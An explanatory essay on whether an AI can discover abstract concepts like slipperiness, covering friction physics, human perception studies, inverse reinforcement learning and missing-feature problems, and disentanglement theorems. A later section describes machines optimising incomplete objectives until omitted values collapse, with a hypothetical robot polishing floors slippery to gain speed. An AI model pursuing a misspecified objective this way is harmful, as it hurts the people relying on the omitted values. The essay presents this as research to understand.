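# Can an AI Form Abstract Concepts Such as Slipperiness on Its Own?

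## What is slipperiness, and what would it take to have the concept?

Slipperiness is the ease with which one surface slides over another. Most adults would use the word "slippery" for a wet bathroom floor, a frozen pond and an oily patch in a garage, although these have little else in common. They would also use it for an unfamiliar surface after slipping on it. Abstraction is grouping different situations by something that matters in all of them, and the result is a concept. Whether an artificial intelligence can do this without people having done it first is an open question, and slipperiness is a convenient test case because it is so ordinary.

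A machine can learn to handle slippery floors in two ways. Engineers can measure slipperiness and give the machine the number, so it only has to learn how much the number matters, for instance how long a detour a person would make to avoid a wet patch. Or they can give it only camera images and the forces on its feet, and leave it to discover that there is a property worth tracking. Most researchers consider the second task much harder, partly because of the physics.

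### The physics of slipping

Physicists express slipperiness as the coefficient of friction, usually written µ. It is the friction force F between two surfaces divided by the load N that presses them together:

µ = F / N

The coefficient of friction, µ, is the sideways force on an object divided by the force pressing it against the surface. Both are forces, so µ has no unit, and a low value means the surfaces are slippery. The static coefficient uses the force that just starts the object moving, and the kinetic coefficient uses the force that keeps it sliding at a steady speed. For example, gravity presses a 10 kg box onto a level floor with about 98 newtons. If a sideways pull of 49 newtons just gets the box moving, the static coefficient is 49/98, or 0.5. If 39 newtons then keeps it sliding at a steady speed, the kinetic coefficient is about 0.4. *The (Un)ideal Physicist* (Karimpur, Wolf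 and Fiehler, 2024) gives values between 0.2 and 0.5 for wood on glass and close to zero for ice on ice.

You can also measure static friction without pulling the object, by placing it on a board and tilting the board until the object starts to slide. At an angle θ, the part of the weight that pulls down the slope is mg sin θ, and friction can resist with at most µmg cos θ. The object starts to slide when the two are equal. Mass and gravity cancel, which leaves µ = tan θ. If the object starts to slide at 16.8°, the coefficient is about 0.30, whatever the object weighs, so a full bottle and an empty one slide off a tray at the same angle.

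Kinetic friction can be measured from how quickly a sliding object slows down. On a level floor, the deceleration is the coefficient of friction, µ, times gravitational acceleration, g, so a box that slows by 2 metres per second every second has a coefficient of about 0.2. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, chose friction as a test for computer vision because a system cannot get it from a single frame and has to follow the motion. To find the true coefficients for their real videos, they dragged each object over each surface at constant speed with a spring gauge and divided the reading by the object's weight.

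Friction arises between two surfaces, so it can differ for each pairing of object and floor. In *Shoe Sole Tread Designs and Outcomes of Slipping and Falling*, volunteers walked over an area coated with glycerol in every trial, while the sole treads and the grooves in the floor varied. The volunteers could not see the treads and approached the area with much the same stride each time, so the differences in how far and how fast they slid came from the combination of sole and floor. Slipperiness also depends on the walker. A slip happens when a step requires more friction than the shoe and floor can provide, so a floor that is fine for a stroll may be slippery for someone running.

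Slippery things also don't look alike. Ice, oil and soapy water are shiny. Dust, sand and talc also make people slip, but they make a floor look dull. Wax makes a hardwood floor more slippery, while linoleum has better grip when it is clean and shiny than when it is dusty. Loose gravel looks like none of these. A learner that sorted floors by appearance would not end up with a category for slipperiness.

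### How people judge slippery ground

People clearly have the concept of slipperiness, so their performance gives some idea of the standard machines should meet, which is lower than one might expect.

Psychologists at New York University asked 150 undergraduates how they would tell by eye that a floor was slippery. Of the replies, 91% mentioned shine and 59% mentioned contaminants such as spills, wax and ice. The researchers then painted boards black, blue or white at three levels of gloss and measured each board's friction by tilting it until a nylon-covered lead block slid. The coefficient of friction averaged 0.78 for the flat paint, 0.50 for the satin and 0.38 for the high gloss, and colour made little difference. The usual threshold for safe walking is 0.5. Sixteen students rated how shiny each board looked, and another sixteen rated how slippery it looked, from four steps away, from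 two steps away and with their toes at its edge.

Across the combinations of gloss, colour and distance, one group's average slipperiness ratings correlated at 0.93 with the other group's average shine ratings. Individual slipperiness ratings correlated with measured friction at only −0.32, though averaging tends to strengthen correlations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The glossy white boards caused the most trouble because they began to look shiny only when people were almost standing on them, and walkers need three or four steps' notice to adjust their gait. From four steps away, their mean shine rating was 1.5 out of 7, against 5.1 for glossy black. In a further experiment, 18 people chose which of two boards they would rather cross to avoid slipping. From four steps away, they chose glossy white over glossy black on 94% of trials, although the white board was if anything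 more slippery, with a measured friction of 0.35 against 0.38.

So shine is a real but weak cue, and people rely on it too much. *State of science*, a review of research on slips, trips and falls at work, supports the finding for dry floors. A fall, however, is poor evidence that somebody lacks the concept. In one set of workplace cases in the review, 65% of the people had not noticed the hazard underfoot just before the incident. Usually they were looking at something else (45% of cases); failure to recognise the hazard accounted for 5%.

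Touch is a better guide to slipperiness than sight, but it has limits. *Friction sensing mechanisms for perception and motor control* (Khamis, Afzal and colleagues) reports that touching a surface without sliding over it may not give people any friction information they can perceive. In *Foot rubbing evaluation of friction between shoe and flooring*, roughly half of the participants or more could judge slip resistance adequately by rubbing a shoe on the floor, with no training. But people do not readily apply what they feel in one place to another. In *Gauging possibilities for action based on friction underfoot* (Joh, Adolph and colleagues, 2007), adults stood on a flat platform with a low-, medium- or high-friction surface and judged which slopes ahead they could manage. Although they had the relevant evidence underfoot, they overestimated their ability on slippery slopes and underestimated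 it on grippy ones. Their accuracy improved only when they were in contact with the slope itself.

Karimpur and colleagues found a different confusion, between friction and weight. Their 79 participants estimated how far a board could tilt before a cube on it slid. The cubes came in two weights and had either cardboard or foam rubber underneath, and the two materials gave true angles of about 17° and 21°. Some participants pushed the cubes, lifted them, or did both; others watched an experimenter do so, live or on video. Weight is irrelevant here, as the bottles on the tray show, yet people expected heavier cubes to stay in place longer. Even those who had both pushed and lifted a cube, and so had all they needed to separate friction from weight, did not do so. They seem to have averaged the two sensations instead. Handling the cubes made people more sensitive to friction than watching a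 video did, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

In *Learning from falling* (Joh and Adolph, 2006), children aged 15 to 39 months and adults walked into a foam pit with conspicuous markings. Children in every age group needed several falls to learn to avoid it, though more of the older children learned from a single fall, as adults typically do. This is the relevant kind of learning from experience, but the ground was soft rather than slippery. The pit also looked the same every time, so a child could avoid it by remembering the markings. That would not be enough to recognize that an unfamiliar-looking patch elsewhere poses the same problem.

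### Features, rewards and concepts

The raw state of a household robot carrying soup across a kitchen is its unprocessed input: camera pixels, joint positions and the forces on its feet. A feature is a measurement computed from the situation, such as the distance to the nearest wall or the slipperiness of the floor ahead. Shine is also a feature, but not a very good one for judging slipperiness. Researchers call the link between a cue and the right answer a spurious correlation when it holds in the training examples but not in general.

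A reward function scores situations or courses of action by how desirable they are. The robot's might subtract one point for every second of delay and five for every metre of slippery floor. A machine can learn a suitable penalty for slippery floor from people's behaviour, but it can't apply that penalty unless the system has a feature that measures slipperiness.

A latent variable is a quantity inside a learned model that nobody measured directly and that helps explain the model's observations. Suppose the robot learns to predict where its feet will end up, and a number inside its model rises on ice, wet tile and gravel but stays low on carpet. That number would be a latent variable and a promising candidate for a concept of slipperiness. A concept, or abstraction, is a category or quantity that groups situations that look different but matter in the same way, and that a learner can reuse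 in new tasks.

Reusing what has been learned is the demanding part, and discussions of machine abilities often overlook it by treating good behaviour on slippery floors as proof of the concept. A robot that shuffles everywhere with short, flat-footed steps will rarely slip, and it need not distinguish ice from carpet. Skill can also be narrow, in people as much as in machines. Twelve-month-olds with plenty of crawling experience can judge which slopes they can crawl down to within about two degrees, but twelve-month-olds who have just begun to walk step straight over the edge of impossibly steep ones. What the crawlers have learned about slopes seems to apply only to crawling.

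An internal quantity that tracks slipperiness is a bigger achievement, but it is still not enough for a concept. The quantity may be mixed up with another property, just as Karimpur's participants confused friction with weight. Or it may be usable in only one activity, so that the robot steps carefully on a wet floor but then stands a ladder on it.

Someone who has the concept of slipperiness can use it in ways unrelated to how they learned it. Karimpur and colleagues point out that low friction is a nuisance in a car tyre but helps anyone moving a heavy couch, so slipperiness is not the same as danger. A system that had only learned to label some floors as bad would avoid a polished corridor both when carrying soup and when moving a couch. One that had learned about slipperiness should avoid the corridor with the soup but be willing to use it for the couch. Testing for this properly is difficult,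 and the human evidence suggests some leniency. The adults on the platform failed to apply what they felt underfoot to a slope in front of them, yet nobody would conclude that they had no idea what slippery means.

### Where a feature comes from

If a machine does have a slipperiness feature, the next thing to ask is who did the work. There are four possible sources.

The feature may be given, meaning that designers wrote it in. *Higher coactivations of lower limb muscles increase stability during walking* uses a computer simulation of human gait with five slippery terrains, made by lowering the ground's friction coefficient from its normal 0.8 to values between 0.20 and 0.40. Slipperiness in such a simulation is a number in the program, and a designer who passes that number to a learning system has given the system the feature.

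People may deliberately teach an AI the concept. In *Friction from Vision*, a study of how well humans and algorithms can predict the friction between a surface and a robot's foot, Brandão, Hashimoto and Takanishi (2016) published a set of images annotated with people's judgements of friction. A robot that learned to see slipperiness from these labels would have been taught the concept. It would presumably also learn people's mistakes, including their tendency to assume that shiny surfaces are slippery.

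An AI's concept of slipperiness may be inherited, meaning absorbed from data that people made for other purposes. A language model trained on many sentences about icy pavements and banana skins can give sensible advice about both without having a body. Humans also inherit much of what they know about slipperiness. Some of the New York undergraduates, for example, said they would recognize a slippery floor by the warning sign.

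The system may instead have discovered the concept through its own experience. For example, a robot slides on wet tile, later on gravel, and then on a dusty step. Its predictions improve once it treats these as cases of the same thing, without any label or text linking them.

Real systems mix these sources, and even discovery is never entirely independent. Every learner starts with sensors it did not choose and an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one explanation over others that fit the data equally well. Infants get their bias from evolution, while robots get theirs from engineers. The choice of sensor alone can determine much of what is left to discover. If a robot's foot has a gauge that reads both sideways force and load, the robot can calculate the coefficient of friction whenever the foot slides by dividing the first reading by the second. A robot with only a camera has to infer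 slipperiness from how things slow down, or rely on how shiny the surface looks. The learner's environment matters too. The five slippery terrains in the gait simulation differ from one another in a single number, so a learner trained on them would have only one difference to find. On a real kitchen floor, the colour, the lighting, the spill and the sole of the shoe all vary at once.

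## How does a machine learn a reward when the features are given, and what happens when one is missing?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes what people do and infers a reward function that describes what they care about, assuming that they are pursuing that reward. In classic IRL, designers supply the features and the machine estimates only how much each one counts.

### Two routes to the dining room

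Suppose a robot watches someone carry soup from a kitchen to a dining room. Route A is 10 metres over a wet polished floor, and route B is 14 metres over dry carpet. The robot has two features for each route: the length in metres and a slip score from 0 (safe) to 1 (most slippery). Route A scores 0.6 for slip and route B scores 0.

Traditional IRL uses a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

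R = w·φ = (length weight × length) + (slip weight × slip)

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. If the person's weights are −1 per metre and −10 per unit of slip, the two routes score:

R(A) = (−1 × 10) + (−10 × 0.6) = −16

R(B) = (−1 × 14) + (−10 × 0) = −14

B is better by two points, so a perfectly consistent person would always take it. Real people are less consistent, and IRL usually allows for this with the Boltzmann model, which borrows a formula from physics. It makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward:

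P(path) ∝ exp(βR(path))

The number β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the better route wins more often. With β = 1, the probability of taking B is

P(B) = e⁻¹⁴ / (e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻¹⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If route A had a slip score of 0.4, both routes would score −14 and the model would predict an even split. On a dry day, when both slip scores are 0, A scores −10 and B still scores −14, so the model predicts that the same person takes B about 2% of the time. The model predicts that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, which is reasonable for lapses of attention but less so for habits and false beliefs.

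### Estimating the weights

The robot has to infer the weights from the choices it sees. In 2004 the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published a method for this that relies on a property of linear rewards, which Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) also use in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. The average reward over many trips is the sum of each feature's average multiplied by its weight. On wet days, the person above walks 13.5 metres per trip on average and meets an average slip of 0.07. Anyone else with the same two averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

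So the robot can do as well as the person without finding the exact weights, as long as it matches the person's feature averages. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative tried so far by the widest margin. It then works out the best behaviour for those weights, adds that behaviour to the alternatives, and repeats until the robot's averages are close to the person's.

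Later work combined feature matching with the Boltzmann model. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for a linear reward. The learner compares the average features of the person's trips with the averages that its current weights predict, and it shifts each weight in the direction of the difference. Say the robot has seen equal numbers of wet and dry days. It starts with both weights at zero, so it predicts that the person will choose at random, with trips averaging 12 metres in length and 0.15 in slip. The person's real averages are 11.8 metres and 0.04. Both are lower than predicted, so the robot lowers both weights. With β fixed at 1, the differences disappear when the weights reach −1 for length and −10 for slip.

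The robot needs both kinds of day. Under the Boltzmann model, taking B 88% of the time means that B is ahead by two points, so the wet days establish only that

(4 × length weight) − (0.6 × slip weight) = 2

The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do a length weight of +0.5 and a slip weight of 0. We can tell which pair is right from the dry days, when slip plays no part. Taking B 2% of the time on those days means that four extra metres lower the score by four points, so the length weight is −1. Putting that into the wet-day equation gives a slip weight of −10.

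This is also why a few demonstrations can be enough. The robot has to learn only two weights, one per feature, however many pixels its camera has. Bobu and Wiggert's team point out that, in general, a short list of features greatly reduces the number of reward functions that could explain what the person did. A handful of trips won't distinguish 88% from 80%, so the weights will be only roughly right at first. The robot can also apply them to routes it has never seen. A new 11-metre shortcut with a slip score of 0.1 scores −12, so on a wet day the robot should choose it over both A and B.

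*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows how little data a real robot can need to learn a reward from given features. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers supplied three features: the efficiency of the motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. For ten of the twelve people, one demonstration was enough for the robot to infer with high confidence that distance from the laptop was the feature that mattered. The task was easier because the robot had only a coarse grid of possible weightings to choose from.

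### Taking slipperiness away

Without the slip feature, and with the length weight still at −1, route A scores −10 and route B scores −14 in all weather, so the model predicts that the person will take B about 2% of the time. That is right for dry days, but on wet days the person takes B 88% of the time.

Further learning makes this worse. Suppose the robot watches only on wet days. It expects an average trip of 10.1 metres but sees 13.5, so it keeps raising the length weight, past zero, until the weight reaches +0.5. A then scores 5 and B scores 7, and the model predicts B 88% of the time, which matches the data exactly. The robot has learned that long routes are good, so it will take B on dry days too, and if shown a 40-metre loop through the garage, it will prefer that to both.

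The person was avoiding the wet floor, but the robot has no feature for wet floors, so it can only explain the person's behavior by length. Because its predictions now match the wet-day data, that data would not reveal the mistake.

Bobu and Bajcsy's team found a similar problem with a physical robot. Their robot could represent distance from the table but not whether a cup was upright. When a person pushed the arm to straighten the cup, the push also changed the cup's height a little. A standard learning algorithm treated each push as evidence of how far from the table the person wanted the cup, so it learned a preference the person didn't have and produced a wavering path.

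### How a machine can notice the gap

The robot has a better chance if it sees varied conditions. The figures below are for a robot that has only the length feature and watches the same person on different mixtures of days.

| Trips observed | Best-fitting length weight | Predicted share of trips by B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry days only | −1 | 2% |
| Wet days only | +0.5 | 88% |
| Half wet, half dry | −0.05 | 45% |

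In the last row, the two kinds of day favor opposite weights, so the weight that best fits both is close to zero. The robot therefore models the person as choosing routes almost at random, though the real person is quite predictable, and this mismatch is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

Most IRL systems fix β in advance, but Bobu and Bajcsy's team measured this sign by estimating β together with the weights. Doubling every weight and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so they fixed the overall size of the weights. With length as the only feature, its weight must then be either −1 or +1, and β sets how strongly length affects the predictions. The estimated β is 1 for the dry days, 0.5 for the wet days and 0.05 for the mixture. They call β the robot's situational confidence, meaning how well any of its possible reward functions can explain what the person did.

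Their system first treats every combination of weighting and β as equally likely. After each demonstration, it multiplies the probability of each combination by how well that combination predicted the demonstration. If some weighting explains the person's behaviour, probability concentrates on that weighting at a high β. If none does, probability spreads over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. The system calculates how surprising a demonstration is by comparing it with other things the person might have done. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the researchers used a sample of 1,500.

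They tested this by asking the 12 participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's three features measured. The probabilities spread out at low β, as they should. Participants then gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position, where some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot was highly confident but wrong about those paths. Distance from the laptop misled it in the same way that length misled the wet-days-only robot. A known feature that correlates with the missing one can completely hide its absence, and only demonstrations in which the two vary separately will reveal it.

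For physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot while it is working, there is a quicker estimate. The robot works out which of its known features the push changed, and then calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Bobu and Wiggert's team give the estimate as

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the person's push and a* is the gentlest equivalent. Suppose someone pushes with a force of 5 units and the robot calculates that 4.9 would have done. The difference between the squares is about 1. If 3 units would have done, the difference is 16, and the confidence is about a sixteenth as high. The reasoning is that people don't waste effort. Someone who shoves the robot sideways around a puddle will change its distance from the table slightly, but this would be a very inefficient way to adjust that distance, so the person probably had something else in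 mind. When β falls below a chosen threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The earlier system had no way to acquire a feature, so it gave less weight to corrections it couldn't explain. In a study with another 12 people, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour than the standard algorithm when the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, and there was no detectable difference when the robot had the feature. The gain came from avoiding false lessons, and the robot still didn't learn what the person wanted. In the soup example, a robot like this would no longer conclude that long routes are good, but it would keep walking across the wet floor.

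### What low confidence leaves open

A low β indicates that no combination of the known features explains the person's behaviour, but a single number can't describe the missing feature. Any feature that separates wet days from dry ones would fix the robot's predictions, whether it was slipperiness, the shine of the floor, the humidity, or a cleaner's trolley in the corridor. A robot that adopted the trolley as its new feature would regain its confidence, but it would still walk into a spill when no trolley was there.

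Low confidence may also mean that no feature is missing and the person is making mistakes. After seeing a mixture of days, the length-only robot predicts B on 45% of trips. It would learn much the same model by watching someone who never looked at the floor and chose a door at random. Bobu and Bajcsy's team saw this confusion even when the robot had the relevant feature. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table and scored each path by adding up its distance from the table at every point. The best path by this measure drops to the tabletop at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural, and the robot treated this as noise. It couldn't get a clear answer from any single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together. The researchers also describe the opposite error, in which the robot mistakes the effect of a missing feature for slight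 human noise. They expect this error to become more common as robots consider richer sets of reward functions.

People's judgements of slipperiness would cause this kind of trouble. Shine misled the participants in New York, who mostly chose the boards with slightly less friction. A robot that measured friction perfectly would have had the right feature but still found their choices hard to explain, and it might even have concluded that they liked slippery floors. It would need to know how people misjudge floors to interpret the choices correctly.

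More data about a person's behaviour will not always show whether they did what they wanted or made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), represent a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any real robot could know. Even then, many combinations of reward and planner fit that behaviour. For example, someone who takes the carpet might dislike slipping and plan well, or might love slipping and reliably do the opposite of what they want.

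Preferring simple explanations would barely help the machine reject the second story, however absurd it seems, because that story only reverses two signs and is hardly more complicated than the first. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and their argument requires a reasonable programming language, which they can define only loosely. I find it hard to think of a sensible language that would let the robot avoid the problem, though.

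People interpret one another using shared assumptions about how humans make mistakes. For example, we assume that a person who slips on ice did not want to. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that designers would have to build such assumptions into the machine, because it cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

### Asking better questions

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines how a robot can find out which features a person has taught badly. People can't attend to everything at once, so someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may take great care around a laptop but forget about their own distance from the mug. The robot uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the features the person neglected, and a language model to identify which of these are irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple.

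The robot then keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Next it shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features, explains what to look at, and asks which movement is better. In simulation, starting from these revised beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward.

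This is more informative than a single β because the robot can name the feature it is unsure about, but only if that feature is already on its list. Merker and colleagues call a feature "underspecified" when the robot can measure it but the person has taught it poorly. They assume that designers, earlier learning or a language model can supply the candidate features. If slip were on the list and the person had only demonstrated on dry days, the robot could ask about a wet route and a dry one. Without slip on the list, the robot could not distinguish two routes that differed only in slip, so it would not ask about them.

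### What a missing feature can cost

Haug and colleagues calculated how badly a robot can do when it copies a person without seeing everything the person cares about. Their measure, the teaching risk, considers changes in behaviour that the learner cannot see at all and asks how much the true reward could change as a result. Written out, it is

ρ = the largest value of w*·v, over all changes v that are invisible to the learner and have size 1 or less

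where w* is the person's true list of weights, scaled to have size 1. The risk runs from 0, when everything that matters is visible, to 1, when nothing is. In the soup example, a robot that sees only length has a teaching risk of 10/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.995. A robot that sees only slip has a risk of about 0.1.

Route C is 14 metres long, like B, but wet, with a slip score of 0.6. Its true reward is −20. The length-only robot can't tell B from C, so it could try to match a person who always takes B by always taking C. It would lose six points on every trip and detect no difference between its choices and the person's. Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner matches the person exactly on the features it can see, the loss is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the difference in their full feature averages. Here that is 0.995 × 0.6, which is six points once the scaling of the weights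 is undone, so the loss is as large as the bound allows. If the match is only approximate, the bound has an extra term for the mismatch.

The result assumes a world with finitely many states, a true reward that is linear in features the teacher knows, and a learner that sees some linear transformation of those features, such as a subset of them. The risk also depends on the features' units, so measuring length in centimetres would change it. Its value therefore means little without knowing how far the features can vary.

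Better demonstrations don't necessarily help. Haug and colleagues give the example of five cells in a row, with rewards rising from −1 at the left end to +1 at the right, and a learner that can see only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert heads for the right end and stays near it. The learner can match what it sees equally well by heading for the left end, which is the worst thing it could do. A teacher who stays around the middle gives a poorer demonstration, but the learner's worst possible copy of it is much less harmful.

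The bound describes the worst case, and typical results are better. In experiments on a grid with 100 features, many learners given random partial views did well even at fairly high teaching risk. Results became more consistent as the risk fell.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximizes an incomplete objective. The world has several attributes and a person wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes, so it keeps improving those by taking resources from the rest. If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value.

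One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and it eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Their main theorem is that any incomplete objective will eventually leave the person below any given level of well-being if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough to do that much harm. The model also assumes that the machine pursues its objective to the limit and that nobody changes the objective along the way.

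A robot choosing between two existing corridors doesn't meet these conditions, since the worst it can do is take the wrong corridor. A robot with permission to refit the building comes closer. If its objective rewards speed and leaves out grip, it has a reason to replace carpet with polished tile, and then to keep polishing. Friction can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited to however bad a frictionless building would be, though that would still be bad for people carrying things through it.

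*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this result among arguments for limiting how strongly machines optimise objectives that may be wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is for the machine to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult when the things to leave unchanged are many and unknown. A robot with no measure of slipperiness, for example, cannot directly check that it is keeping slipperiness constant.

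The other remedy is for a person to revise the objective regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This produces steady improvement for a while if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. In the refitted building, somebody would have to notice the floors getting slippery and add grip to the objective before the robot reached the next corridor.

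## Why is discovering a feature thought to be harder than weighting one?

So far, a person has either supplied the slip feature or noticed that it was missing. A robot that has to find the feature itself must search many more possibilities than one that only has to weight it, and several features may fit its experience equally well however long it searches. Both problems have partial solutions, and researchers disagree about how hard the remaining difficulties are.

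### The number of possible categories

A robot with k given features has k weights to learn. Suppose instead that it has no features, only five yes-or-no sensors that report whether a floor is shiny, wooden, wet, cold and dark. Five sensors can produce 2⁵ = 32 different readings. A category is a choice of which readings belong together, and each reading can be in or out, so the number of possible categories is

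2^(2⁵) = 2³² = 4,294,967,296

In general, n sensors allow 2^(2ⁿ) categories. For ten sensors this number has 309 digits, and a camera has millions of pixels.

If the robot multiplies each raw sensor reading by a weight, adds up the results and calls the floor slippery when the total passes a threshold, it can produce only 94,572 of these categories, or about one in 45,000. Slipperiness could easily be one it can't produce. Waxed hardwood and dusty linoleum are both slippery, so shiny wood and dull linoleum belong in the category, while dull wood and shiny linoleum don't. No weights for shine and wood can produce this grouping, because shine would have to raise the total on wood and lower it on linoleum, and a single weight can't do both. The robot needs a new feature that combines the two sensors.

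Counting the examples the robot needs is fairer than comparing 4.3 billion categories with five weights, since each weight can take infinitely many values. Exactly half of all possible categories include any given reading, so each new labelled example rules out half of those that remain. A robot that treats every category as possible therefore needs labels for all 32 readings. After 31, two categories remain that differ only in whether they include the last reading, so the robot can memorise floors but can't generalise to new ones.

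The robot needs far fewer examples if it considers fewer categories. Suppose it assumes that all slippery floors share certain sensor readings and that the other sensors are irrelevant. That leaves 3⁵ = 243 categories, because each sensor must be on, must be off or doesn't matter. Starting from one slippery floor, the robot can change one reading at a time and check whether the floor is still slippery. Six examples are enough to identify the category, and with a thousand sensors it would need only 1,001.

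The assumption is an inductive bias, and it prevents this robot from ever learning the category that contains both shiny wood and dull linoleum. The search is so large that a learner needs some bias, but a learner with a good bias may need little data.

### Why logic favours no category

Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem", published in 1969, shows why the robot can't avoid choosing a bias by grouping floors that are similar. A frozen pond, an oily garage floor, a carpet and a dry pavement can form 16 different sets, including the empty set and the full one. Four of these sets contain both the pond and the garage floor: the pair alone, the pair with the carpet, the pair with the pavement, and all four surfaces. Every other pair, such as the pond and the carpet, also appears together in four sets. If every set counts as a property its members share, the pond is no more like the garage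 floor than like the carpet.

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point with plums and lawnmowers, which have infinitely many things in common. For example, both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, and neither can hear well.

The theorem treats all properties as equally important, which no working learner does. A robot that walks on the four surfaces will slide on two of them. It will also find that two are indoors and two outdoors, so it can't tell from experience alone which grouping to keep. But if the robot is trying to stay upright, it has a reason to group the surfaces by whether it slides on them rather than by where they are. A learner's body and goals can supply this preference, as evolution presumably did for people.

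In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green therefore equally supports the claim that all emeralds are grue, though the two lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. A robot could likewise form the category "slippery until 2030 and grippy afterwards", and all its experience so far would support that category.

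Goodman argued that whether a category is simple depends on the concepts you start with. "Grue" seems needlessly complicated to us because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define green. Mindermann and Armstrong had the same problem with programming languages, since what counts as simple depends on the language.

A robot's body does provide a starting point. Its foot can detect sliding without a clock, but the dated category requires one, so the dated category is more complicated for this robot. This rules out the strangest categories but leaves some ordinary ones. A robot that has only slipped in winter might settle on "smooth and cold", since detecting cold takes only an ordinary sensor such as a thermometer.

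### What unlabelled data leave undecided

Another approach is to look for the hidden causes of what the robot observes. Researchers call a learned representation disentangled if each variable tracks a single cause. For example, one variable might track a floor's slipperiness and another its brightness. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee a disentangled representation.

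Their theorem concerns two or more hidden factors, z₁, z₂ and so on, that vary independently of one another. It states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f that scramble the factors so thoroughly that every new factor depends on every old one, and yet

f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z

A model built on the scrambled factors can unscramble them before it generates an observation. It then produces the same observations, with the same frequencies, as a model built on the real factors, so a learner can't determine from observations alone which set of factors is real.

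The easiest case to picture has two factors that follow bell curves. Let s be a floor's slipperiness and b its brightness, both measured from the average in units of standard deviation. If you plot many floors on a graph of s against b, you get a round cloud of points. A round cloud looks the same after you turn it, so you can rotate the axes by 45° and define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

These are also independent bell curves with the same average and spread as before. But if a spill makes a floor more slippery by 1 unit without changing its brightness, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71, so neither is slipperiness. Almost any other angle would work as well, which is why there are infinitely many alternatives. The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated, such as a square of evenly spread points. For these, you can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate,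 and then undo the stretching.

The robot can still use scrambled features, because it can recover slipperiness as (u − v)/√2. A penalty of 10 per unit of slipperiness then becomes a weight of −7.07 on u and +7.07 on v. With varied experience, the robot could learn these weights like any others.

The robot can make errors when its experience is narrow. Suppose every floor it trains on has average brightness, so b = 0. A weight of −14.1 on u alone then fits perfectly, and a robot that prefers to use few features could well choose it. On a bright floor of average slipperiness, it would then predict a penalty of 10 where there should be none. A robot with the same preference but with s and b as separate features would have put its weight on s and correctly predicted no penalty.

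*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that with enough labelled examples, even simply copying the label of the most similar example converges on the right answer. Unlabelled examples don't guarantee this, even if there are infinitely many of them.

Locatello and Bauer's team accept that real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. To test whether existing methods do this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images of simple shapes, cars and toys, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, which makes sense if scrambled features work just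 as well when the later training is varied.

### What rewards leave undecided

Rewards show a robot which outcomes people liked, but not what they liked about them. In the soup example, a shine score of 0.8 and a weight of −7.5 would give the wet route the same penalty of 6 as its slip score did. If the wet route is also the only shiny one, no choice between the two routes can show whether people are avoiding shine or slipperiness.

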